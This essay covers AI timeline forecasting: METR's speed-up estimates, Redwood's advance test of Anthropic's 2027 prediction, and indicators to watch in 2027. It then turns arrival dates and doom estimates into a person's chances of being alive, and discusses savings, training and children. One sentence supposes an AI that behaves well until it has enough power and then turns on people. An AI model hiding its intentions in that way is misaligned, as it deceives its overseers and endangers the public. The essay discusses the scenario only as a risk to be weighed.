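In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their August changes as slight, though Kokotajlo's cut his expected remaining wait by about a third. They became somewhat more confident because three methods of dating an AC, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave surprisingly similar answers. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

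Less than three months later, METR's assessment implied an AI speed-up of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, this had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues published their revision quickly and warned that it might contain some modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

METR gave an uncertain estimate of the speed-up, not a direct observation of it, so its report may not justify a move of this size. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the true factor was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. A 4% chance that the factor was at least 1.7 would then become 17%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely, which is hard to defend when METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3.

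The calculation changes if the forecasters already doubted their model, as they said they did. Suppose they had seen a 30% chance that the model was badly wrong and, if it was, a 30% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Their overall probability of such a speed-up would have started at 12%, and METR's report would have raised it to 40%. The report would also have raised their probability that the model was badly wrong from 30% to 45%.

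The forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, and a large move is defensible for people who already doubted the model. But METR's report alone does not justify treating a factor of 1.7 as settled. The surprise is also a reason to put less weight on February 2027, the earliest of their new dates, because that date comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues do say that many other things influenced them.

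How much a forecast should change also depends on what it predicts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. METR's report is direct evidence about how much AI already helps researchers. An explosion also requires better AI to add enough research effort to keep progress accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips.

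A longer record can show whether a forecaster habitually underreacts to evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in 16, so he was probably underreacting in those years. The pattern did not last, as he moved his median later twice in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

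### Tests set in advance

People can explain almost any result after the fact, so it helps to write down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this in late 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks.

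The essay turns this description into three abilities that outsiders could look for. Powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research, do the remote scientific work of most companies in most relevant fields, and do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The author gave it a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

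Powerful AI arriving by the final deadline would be stronger evidence than its failure to arrive. Anthropic's view gives arrival a 50% chance and the author's gives it 6%, so arrival would favour Anthropic's view by a likelihood ratio of 50/6, or about 8 to 1. A miss would favour the author's view by only 94/50, or 1.9 to 1, because a well-calibrated 50% forecast still fails half the time. Earlier milestones can provide more evidence. Anthropic had published few, so the author derived some by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario to make powerful AI arrive in March 2027.

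| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Roughly met by April or May, judging by METR's horizons |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Speed-up possibly met; task length missed |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks of many months | Speed-up disputed; task length missed |
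| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked software projects from scratch | Often met by the spring |
| December 2026 | Full or almost full automation of research engineering | Not met by early December |

The task-length milestones concern engineering tasks inside an AI company, so the verdicts on them depend on the author's guess that AI's horizon on these tasks is half its horizon on METR's. METR's figure of 40 hours in November then becomes 20 hours, a quarter of the two working weeks required by June. OpenAI's internal data imply a much shorter horizon, about 2.2 hours in October. If that is right, its agents had not reached even the March milestone, though Anthropic's may do better.

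The speed-up is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff put it at about fourfold in April and 12-fold in the autumn, but Kwa's estimate was about 2.5-fold. Engineers met the June and September milestones if the staff's figures are right. If Kwa's is right, they narrowly missed the June milestone and fell far short of the September one.

Two predictions in Redwood Research's essay were too low. The essay extrapolated METR's trend to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached that by May 2026. It also forecast that AI companies would have annualised revenue of about $100 billion by early May 2027, which OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached in July 2026.

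Progress was therefore faster than the author expected but slower than Anthropic's prediction required. The author had written in advance that, in this case, he would shorten his timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen theirs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did shorten his in the spring. Such a plan is useful because a believer and a sceptic could otherwise each read the same table as proof that they were right.

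AI companies also set tests for themselves in advance. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's best estimate is that the pace has almost exactly doubled, but its range is 1.3 to 3 times, so it is unclear from this evidence who is right. A threshold is more useful if it is based on something outsiders can measure precisely.

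### What to look for in 2027

These observations would be reasons to change a forecast in 2027.

| Observation | Late 2026 | Reason to shorten | Reason to lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon in November 2027, on the November 2026 tasks | About 40 hours | Well above 205 hours | Well below 205 hours |
| Growth in AI companies' revenue over the year | Eightfold annual rate in spring 2026 | Fourfold or more | Twofold or less |
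| Speed-up from a newer model on METR's fixed research task | 1.8 times | A similar gain again | Little or no gain |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | None | Several, across different subjects | Still none |
| Epoch AI's employee standard | Not met on any task | Met on research tasks | Still not met on any |
| METR's estimate of acceleration across all developers | 1.4 times | About 2 times | Close to 1 |
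| Powerful AI, by Redwood's definition | Absent | Present by 1 July | Absent on 1 July |

The 205-hour threshold is the geometric mean of the 320 hours expected with a four-month doubling time and the 131 hours expected with a seven-month one. Kokotajlo set the two revenue thresholds for 2026, but they would work equally well for 2027. The deadline for powerful AI comes from Redwood. The other thresholds are rough judgements.

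Results on judgement would be the most informative, because the two sides disagree about what they will be. Both sides expect time horizons and benchmark scores to keep rising, but people with long timelines doubt that this will enable AI to choose worthwhile research. If METR's staff were routinely using AI-designed evaluations by the end of 2027, that would be much harder to reconcile with a median date of 2040 than another record in mathematics would be. Similarly, a model that met the employee standard on the research tasks Hong describes would weaken the argument that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work.

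In December 2025, Kokotajlo wished for a good study of coding uplift every six months. METR could provide this by repeating its fixed-task trial as new models come out. One more result would show whether the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 was typical.

More data on Anthropic's own index could help distinguish a steady acceleration from a single jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If both multiples are relative to the same earlier rate, and the underlying pace is 1.63 times that rate instead of METR's 1.9, the index should rise by about 25 points a year after the jump. The two explanations would then differ by only about four points after a year, so a few more models may not be enough to decide between them.

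A missed date can also be uninformative. For example, a pause by governments or companies would leave the AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR in 2027 untested. Similarly, if METR stops publishing time horizons, it won't mean the horizons have stopped growing. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have to stop measuring them by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more.

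### Weak evidence

A single release rarely justifies a large change in a forecast. In August 2025, after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His reasons also included the lack of any large jump in capabilities that year. But a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have been trying to make a cheap model rather than the strongest one it could. If so, GPT-5's modest gains were nearly as likely if AI progress was fast as if it was slow.

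A headline about a forecast is even weaker evidence, because it adds nothing to the forecast and may misstate it. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline, but his median for AGI had moved by less than a year since November.

The mood among AI researchers is also poor evidence. Lifland recalls that he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave some weight to the predictions of company researchers who kept expecting automated research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed an automated coder (AC) would arrive by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would. This is correct, but AI companies would probably have such believers whether or not they were right, so the likelihood ratio is only slightly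 above one.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence than any of these, but parts of it are redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. Without seeing the redacted evidence, readers can't estimate how probable it would be under each explanation, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all published on the assessment within two weeks. To the extent that their shorter timelines come from it, they aren't additional evidence.

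## From an arrival date to the chance of being alive

To be alive in a given number of years, a person has to avoid dying of ordinary causes and also avoid dying because of AI. If the two risks are independent, the chances of avoiding them multiply:

chance of being alive = S × (1 − A × R)

Here S is the chance of living that long in a world without advanced AI, A is the chance that AI arrives early enough to kill people within the period, and R is the chance that AI kills the person if it does arrive that early. A × R is then the overall chance that AI kills the person, and 1 − A × R is the chance that it doesn't.

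The formula is rough. It treats AI only as a danger, although AI could prevent ordinary deaths. It also uses the same R for every arrival date, even though a later arrival might leave more time to make AI safe.

S depends mainly on age. In recent official US life tables, about 95% of 30-year-olds live another 20 years and just under 80% another 40. Only about a third of 70-year-olds live another 20 years, so 20 more years are unlikely for them whatever happens with AI.

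A 30-year-old is unlikely to live 20 more years only if 0.95 × (1 − A × R) is less than one half, which means A × R has to exceed 47%. Even if AI is certain to arrive in time, R has to exceed 47%. If A is 75%, the chance Scott Alexander gives to AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045, R has to exceed 63%. If A is below 47%, no value of R is high enough. Over 40 years, the risk of ordinary death is higher, so A × R has to exceed only about 37%.

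Fast AI progress can raise A to 100% at most. It cannot by itself make an early death likely for a healthy young adult, because that also requires a high R.

### Three forecasts in the formula

Nikola Jurkovic believes it is more likely than not that advanced AI will kill everyone within 20 years. In the discussion below his LessWrong essay, he put the chance of superintelligence within his lifetime at about 85% and the overall chance of doom at about two-thirds. If doom comes only from superintelligence, his R is (2/3) / 0.85, or about 78%.

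A commenter called Nina, who works in AI, told him that he could very probably still raise a family. She roughly estimated a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its creation. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, that both happen. That is no higher than a healthy person's ordinary risk of dying in a single year of their early twenties, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts at 0.05% to 0.08% in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

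Alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given figures between these two. A reply in the LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* quotes him as giving a 40% chance of a singularity, or runaway technological growth, by 2040. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists his probability of doom as 46%.

| Forecast | A | R | A × R | 30-year-old alive at 50 | 70-year-old alive at 90 |
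|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic (lifetime figures) | 85% | 78% | 67% | 32% | 11% |
| Certain arrival, even odds of death | 100% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 17% |
| Christiano (older figures) | 40% | 46% | 18% | 78% | 27% |
| Nina | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 95% | 33% |

Jurkovic's row is the most pessimistic reading of his numbers because it assumes that all the risk he sees in his lifetime falls within 20 years. His 20-year claim implies only that the product is above 50%.

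Christiano's row probably overstates the deaths he expected. His 46%, as he explained in 2023, covered every way people might irreversibly spoil humanity's future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. With that figure as R, the product falls to 8% and the 30-year-old's chance rises to 87%. But his estimates are several years old, and he has become more worried since. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

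Jurkovic's and Nina's estimates of A differ by a factor of about 85, and their estimates of R by a factor of about 16. But if Nina accepted his 85% for A and kept her own 5% for R, her product would still be only about 4%, and the 30-year-old's chance of reaching 50 would fall from 95% to 91%. The progress of 2026 makes her 1% for A very hard to defend. It is much weaker evidence against her 5% for R, because capability trends don't show whether AI would kill anyone.

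### How likely is AI to kill people if it arrives?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no data for calculating a death rate. People who publish estimates are reporting their judgement, and they often answer different questions.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doom | Above 95% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Doom | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Doom | 10–20% |
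| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Doom | Below 0.01% |

The individual estimates come from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader existential catastrophe. Four of the 11 people on its list put the chance of doom at 50% or more. Everyone on the list is well known for their views on AI risk, so we can't tell from it how common such estimates are.

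The survey comes from AI Impacts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the survey's question, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Katja Grace and colleagues, who carried out the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

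The survey's median answer describes a typical researcher, but a reader who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean, because the few who answered 70% might be right. Even if AI is certain to arrive within 20 years, a 30-year-old's chance of reaching 50 is 90% with the median as R and 80% with the mean.

The survey question doesn't mention the arrival of any particular kind of AI, so the answers are estimates of A × R over an unlimited period. If a researcher thinks the dangerous kind of AI will almost certainly arrive one day, their answer is nearly the same as their estimate of R. The question also includes disempowerment, which people could survive, so the answers may overstate the chance of death.

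Non-response could bias the results too. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and one critic suspects that those who worry least about AI never opened the invitation. The critic acknowledges that AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias and found no sign of it in the answers to individual questions.

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have, so their A was probably too low. But correcting A may not change the result much. If they had put the chance of dangerous AI arriving by 2100 at only one in five, raising it to certainty would multiply their estimate by five, to 1.9%. The estimate would come near 47% only if they were also very wrong about R.

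Some estimates already combine A and R. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. About 98% of 30-year-olds ordinarily live another ten years, so at exactly 10% their chance of reaching 40 would be 88%. That risk is alarming for a technology his own employer is building, but a young adult would still be very likely to survive the decade.

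Kauk also put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. These answers shouldn't count as 241 more opinions, because the models learned from much the same human writing, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

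The main reason for a very high R is that people may get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the goals they intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to do this. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't if the first serious failure killed everyone.

Some of the reasons people give low figures concern A instead of R. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, argues that AI improves parts of itself only within frameworks that people have designed, and that this is far from a self-sustaining process. He compares it to the search for the origin of life, in which chemists have made many of a cell's components but not a cell that sustains itself. If he is right, a runaway superintelligence may be a long way off, but the delay wouldn't make it any safer once it existed.

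Nina's doubt concerns R. She distrusts the common argument, which many stories of AI catastrophe rely on, that any sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it were pursuing a single goal above all else. Bostrom gives another reason R might be lower, which is that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. R is then the chance that the AI has the wrong goals multiplied by the chance that such an AI kills a given person. With invented figures of 60% and 50%, R is 30%, so someone can be quite pessimistic about controlling AI and still expect to survive it.

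A person's own risk can also be higher than the risk of extinction. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a further 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity. On average, each person's risk of being killed is then 15%.

### Why decades remain possible

The made-up timeline from the first section gives a 60% chance of arrival within ten years, 85% within 20 and 95% within 40. Its most likely arrival date is only three years away. If we assume that any catastrophe follows arrival immediately, combining this timeline with the life tables gives these chances for a 30-year-old.

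| Conditional risk (R) | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 20 years | Alive in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| 10% | 92% | 87% | 71% |
| 50% | 69% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 45% | 22% | 11% |

If R is 50%, the 30-year-old will more likely than not live another 20 years, but probably not another 40. Whether "several more decades" are likely can therefore depend on whether "several" means two or four. If R is 10%, even 40 more years are likely, despite the very early arrival date.

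Max Harms (2025), in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, made a similar point from a much more pessimistic position. Harms, who works at MIRI, thought 2028 was the most likely year for people to lose control of the Earth, but still saw a decent chance of having decades left. These beliefs are compatible because the most likely year was not the median. In the made-up timeline, 15% of the probability lies more than 20 years away, so someone who is sure that AI will kill everybody on arrival still has a 14% chance of living another 20 years.

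Any delay between arrival and catastrophe raises these chances of survival. An AI might need years to build the factories and robots that would let it operate without people, or it might behave well until it had enough power. If the delay is ten years, only an AI that arrives in the next ten years can kill anyone within 20 years. In the made-up timeline, this lowers A from 85% to 60%. With an R of 50%, the 30-year-old's chance of living another 20 years rises from 55% to about 67%.

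This is also why the loss of control that Christiano warned about in September is not the same as death. The point of no return is only the earliest date for such a catastrophe, and the deaths could come much later or not at all.

A deliberate slowdown can change both A and R. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments delay AI's arrival beyond the next 20 years. In the same example, A falls from 85% to about 60%, which again gives the 30-year-old a 67% chance. If the people pushing for a slowdown also got companies to take more care, so that R fell to 40% even without a long delay, the chance would rise to 72%.

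Support for slowing AI development has grown. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is unsure how much to worry in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, accepts that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term than the institute's work. Researchers' support doesn't make such a treaty likely, because the companies and governments involved are competing with each other.

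### A longer average life and an earlier typical death

"Life expectancy" usually means the mean number of years a person has left. The rationalists' claim that they probably won't live for several more decades is about the median, the time by which they have a 50% chance of having died. The mean and median are normally close, but they can be hundreds of years apart if AI might kill people soon and might also cure ageing.

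Bostrom supposes that medicine from a well-behaved superintelligence would hold everybody's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. At about 0.07% a year, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). They would still die, in accidents for example, but their risk wouldn't rise with age.

Suppose AI arrives in exactly ten years and either immediately kills someone who is 30 today or provides this medicine. If we ignore ordinary deaths before then, that person's remaining years are as follows:

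| Conditional risk (R) | Median years left | Mean years left |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 50 | About 50 |
| 40% | 265 | 850 |
| 60% | 10 | 570 |
| 98% | 10 | 38 |

With an R of 60%, the median falls from 50 years to 10, while the mean rises from 50 to 570. The person will probably be dead at 40, but the 40% chance of living another 1,400 years raises the mean. The mean falls below 50 only when R exceeds about 97%. The median drops abruptly when R passes 50%, because early death then becomes more likely than a very long life.

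People who expect AI to transform the world draw opposite conclusions about everyday risks, depending on which of these numbers they have in mind. The LessWrong essay *How much should we value life?* argues that a 10% chance of living 100,000 years amounts to 10,000 expected years. On that basis, it raises its estimate of the cost of driving's dangers from about $250 a year to about $25,000, and concludes that driving is probably not worth it. By contrast, one person who replied to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car.

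The mean is a poor guide for anybody who values the thousandth extra year less than the first. Bostrom notes that most people would want much better odds than a coin toss before they risked dying now to double their remaining years, although a coin toss would leave their mean lifespan unchanged.

### Bostrom on timing, and why age matters

Bostrom uses the mean to argue that people now alive may gain from superintelligence even if it is very dangerous. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everybody alive today is going to die without some way to stop ageing. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately raises their mean lifespan as long as

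(1 − R) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any R below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, R would have to be below 33%.

Launching immediately or never are not the only options. People could wait while researchers make AI safer, though some of them would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, a person faces an ordinary risk of death of m a year, and research reduces the risk from AI at a rate of k a year. To have the best chance of living to see the launch and then surviving it, the person should want to wait until the risk from AI has fallen to

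R = m / (m + k)

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. A younger adult whose ordinary risk of dying is 0.5% a year should want to delay the launch until the risk from AI is about 5%, which takes more than 23 years. An older person whose ordinary risk is 4% a year should accept a launch when the risk from AI is about 29%, which takes less than six years. The older person should accept more risk because they are much less likely to be alive for a later launch, even though both agree about how dangerous AI is.

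The formula for the chance of being alive shows the same effect if AI can save lives as well as take them. Suppose AI arrives in ten years and survivors then stop dying of ordinary causes. About three-quarters of 70-year-olds live another ten years. If R is 20%, a 70-year-old has a 60% chance of being alive at 90 (0.75 × 0.8), compared with 33% without AI. A 30-year-old's chance of being alive at 50 falls from 95% to 78%. AI raises the 70-year-old's chance of being alive in 20 years if R is below about 56%, but raises the 30-year-old's only if R is below about 3%.

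These calculations assume that AI cures ageing as soon as it arrives, which is optimistic because new treatments need trials and then have to reach patients. For this reason, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths much. He also points out that circumstances matter as well as age, since people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

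In most of his models, the best delay is short. A long delay is best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it at a moderate speed. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the months after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing before putting it to full use.

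He lists many ways a pause could do harm. Developers might move to countries with fewer scruples. Better chips could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced in one dangerous jump when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a related trade-off. A delay gives people more time to make AI safe but also leaves them longer without its help against other dangers, such as engineered diseases. On this account, delay reduces the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all the other dangers combined.

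Olle Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, an age at which Bostrom's argument should begin to appeal, but he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people would quote it to support going faster. People also care about their children and about living in a world they understand, and counting only their own years leaves both out. Bostrom replied that he had examined one moral viewpoint, which considers only the interests of people now alive, and that he would not endorse it as the whole truth.

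That answer limits what anyone can conclude from the 97% figure. At that level of risk, 97 out of 100 people die and the other three live for 1,400 years each. The mean lifespan rises, but hardly anyone would choose this for themselves, let alone for everyone else.

### Losing a familiar life

Jurkovic claims in his essay that AI will probably kill him. He also makes a separate claim, easy to confuse with the first, that even if he survives, the life he had hoped for, with a family in a world much like today's, will no longer be possible. He thinks survivors might live in a utopia for billions of years, but he would still miss the ordinary life.

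The second claim depends only on A, because transformative AI changes the world whether or not it kills people. With the made-up timeline and an R of 10%, a 30-year-old has an 85% chance of seeing transformative AI within 20 years and an 87% chance of still being alive then. That person has good reason to doubt that they will have a conventional career and retirement, but it would be a mistake to infer that they will probably die young.

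In a related objection, Nina told Jurkovic that he could probably still raise children if he wanted to, and that his reluctance to bring them into an unfamiliar world was a different matter. Parents have always raised children for a future unlike their own past, though transformative AI would make the difference much larger. Jurkovic replied that he had meant raising a child to 18, which he could not do if everybody died within 19 years.

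### Savings, study and children

Some people who replied in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* have already changed their plans. One gave up an extreme attempt to retire early and now spends more. Others worry less about pensions, are planning a long-postponed holiday or have stopped bothering with their long-term health. One found that eating badly made them feel worse straight away, regardless of AI timelines.

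For someone saving money, the risk of death has the same effect as a lower rate of return. An A × R of 18% over 20 years, as in Christiano's row, is equivalent to losing about 1% a year. An investment that returns 5% a year after inflation is then worth making if 4% would have been enough without the risk. Jurkovic's two-thirds is equivalent to losing 5.5% a year, which cancels the whole return.

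AI could also make savings pointless for people who survive, by making everybody rich. In that case A matters instead of A × R. With an A of 40% over 20 years, the loss is at most about 2.6% a year, and with 85% it is at most about 9.5%. But savings could become more valuable if AI took people's jobs before governments arranged other income for them. Several people in the thread keep investments in case this happens.

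Long training raises a similar problem. A newly qualified doctor in India wrote in the thread that he was avoiding specialist training that would take more than ten years. He thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties. He was still trying to save money and move to a richer country, because his choices could make a great difference if AI arrived slowly, though little if it arrived suddenly.

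That is a good but incomplete argument against abandoning a plan. If everyone dies in ten years, a person who spent those years training and saving will have lost time and money they could have enjoyed. The sensible adjustment is to give somewhat more weight to the near future, by an amount that depends on A × R. Over four years of study, an annual risk of 1% means about a 4% chance of dying before finishing, and an annual risk of 5.5% means about a 20% chance.

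People who agree on the chance of an early death still disagree about whether to have children, because the choice also depends on how they value a short life. The Indian doctor intends to have children, although he thinks they may not survive childhood, because he believes a short life can be worth living. In the discussion of Jurkovic's essay, one person would have preferred to exist even if their parents had known they would die at ten. Another thought it wrong to create a child whom the parents expect to die early. A third pointed out that around half of all children in history died before they were 15, and people still had families.

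Most people carry on as before, even if they take the danger seriously. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The essay notes that the same people go to work and use chatbots. They may not believe what they told the pollsters, or they may be responding reasonably to a risk that few individuals can reduce.

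CyrilB (2025) asked readers of a forum, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* One answered that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. Another, a university teacher, said he would keep spending time with his family and doing a job he loves, however long he had left.

The best case against overturning one's plans is that saving for an old age one never reaches does less harm than reaching it without savings. Someone who saves a tenth of their income for ten years and then dies has given up a tenth of their spending in those years, while someone who stops saving and lives to 90 may be poor for decades. If a person pays the same amount into a pension every year from 30 to 65 and earns 5% a year after inflation, the first ten years of payments provide almost half of the final sum. Skipping them is therefore expensive if AI turns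 out to be late or harmless.
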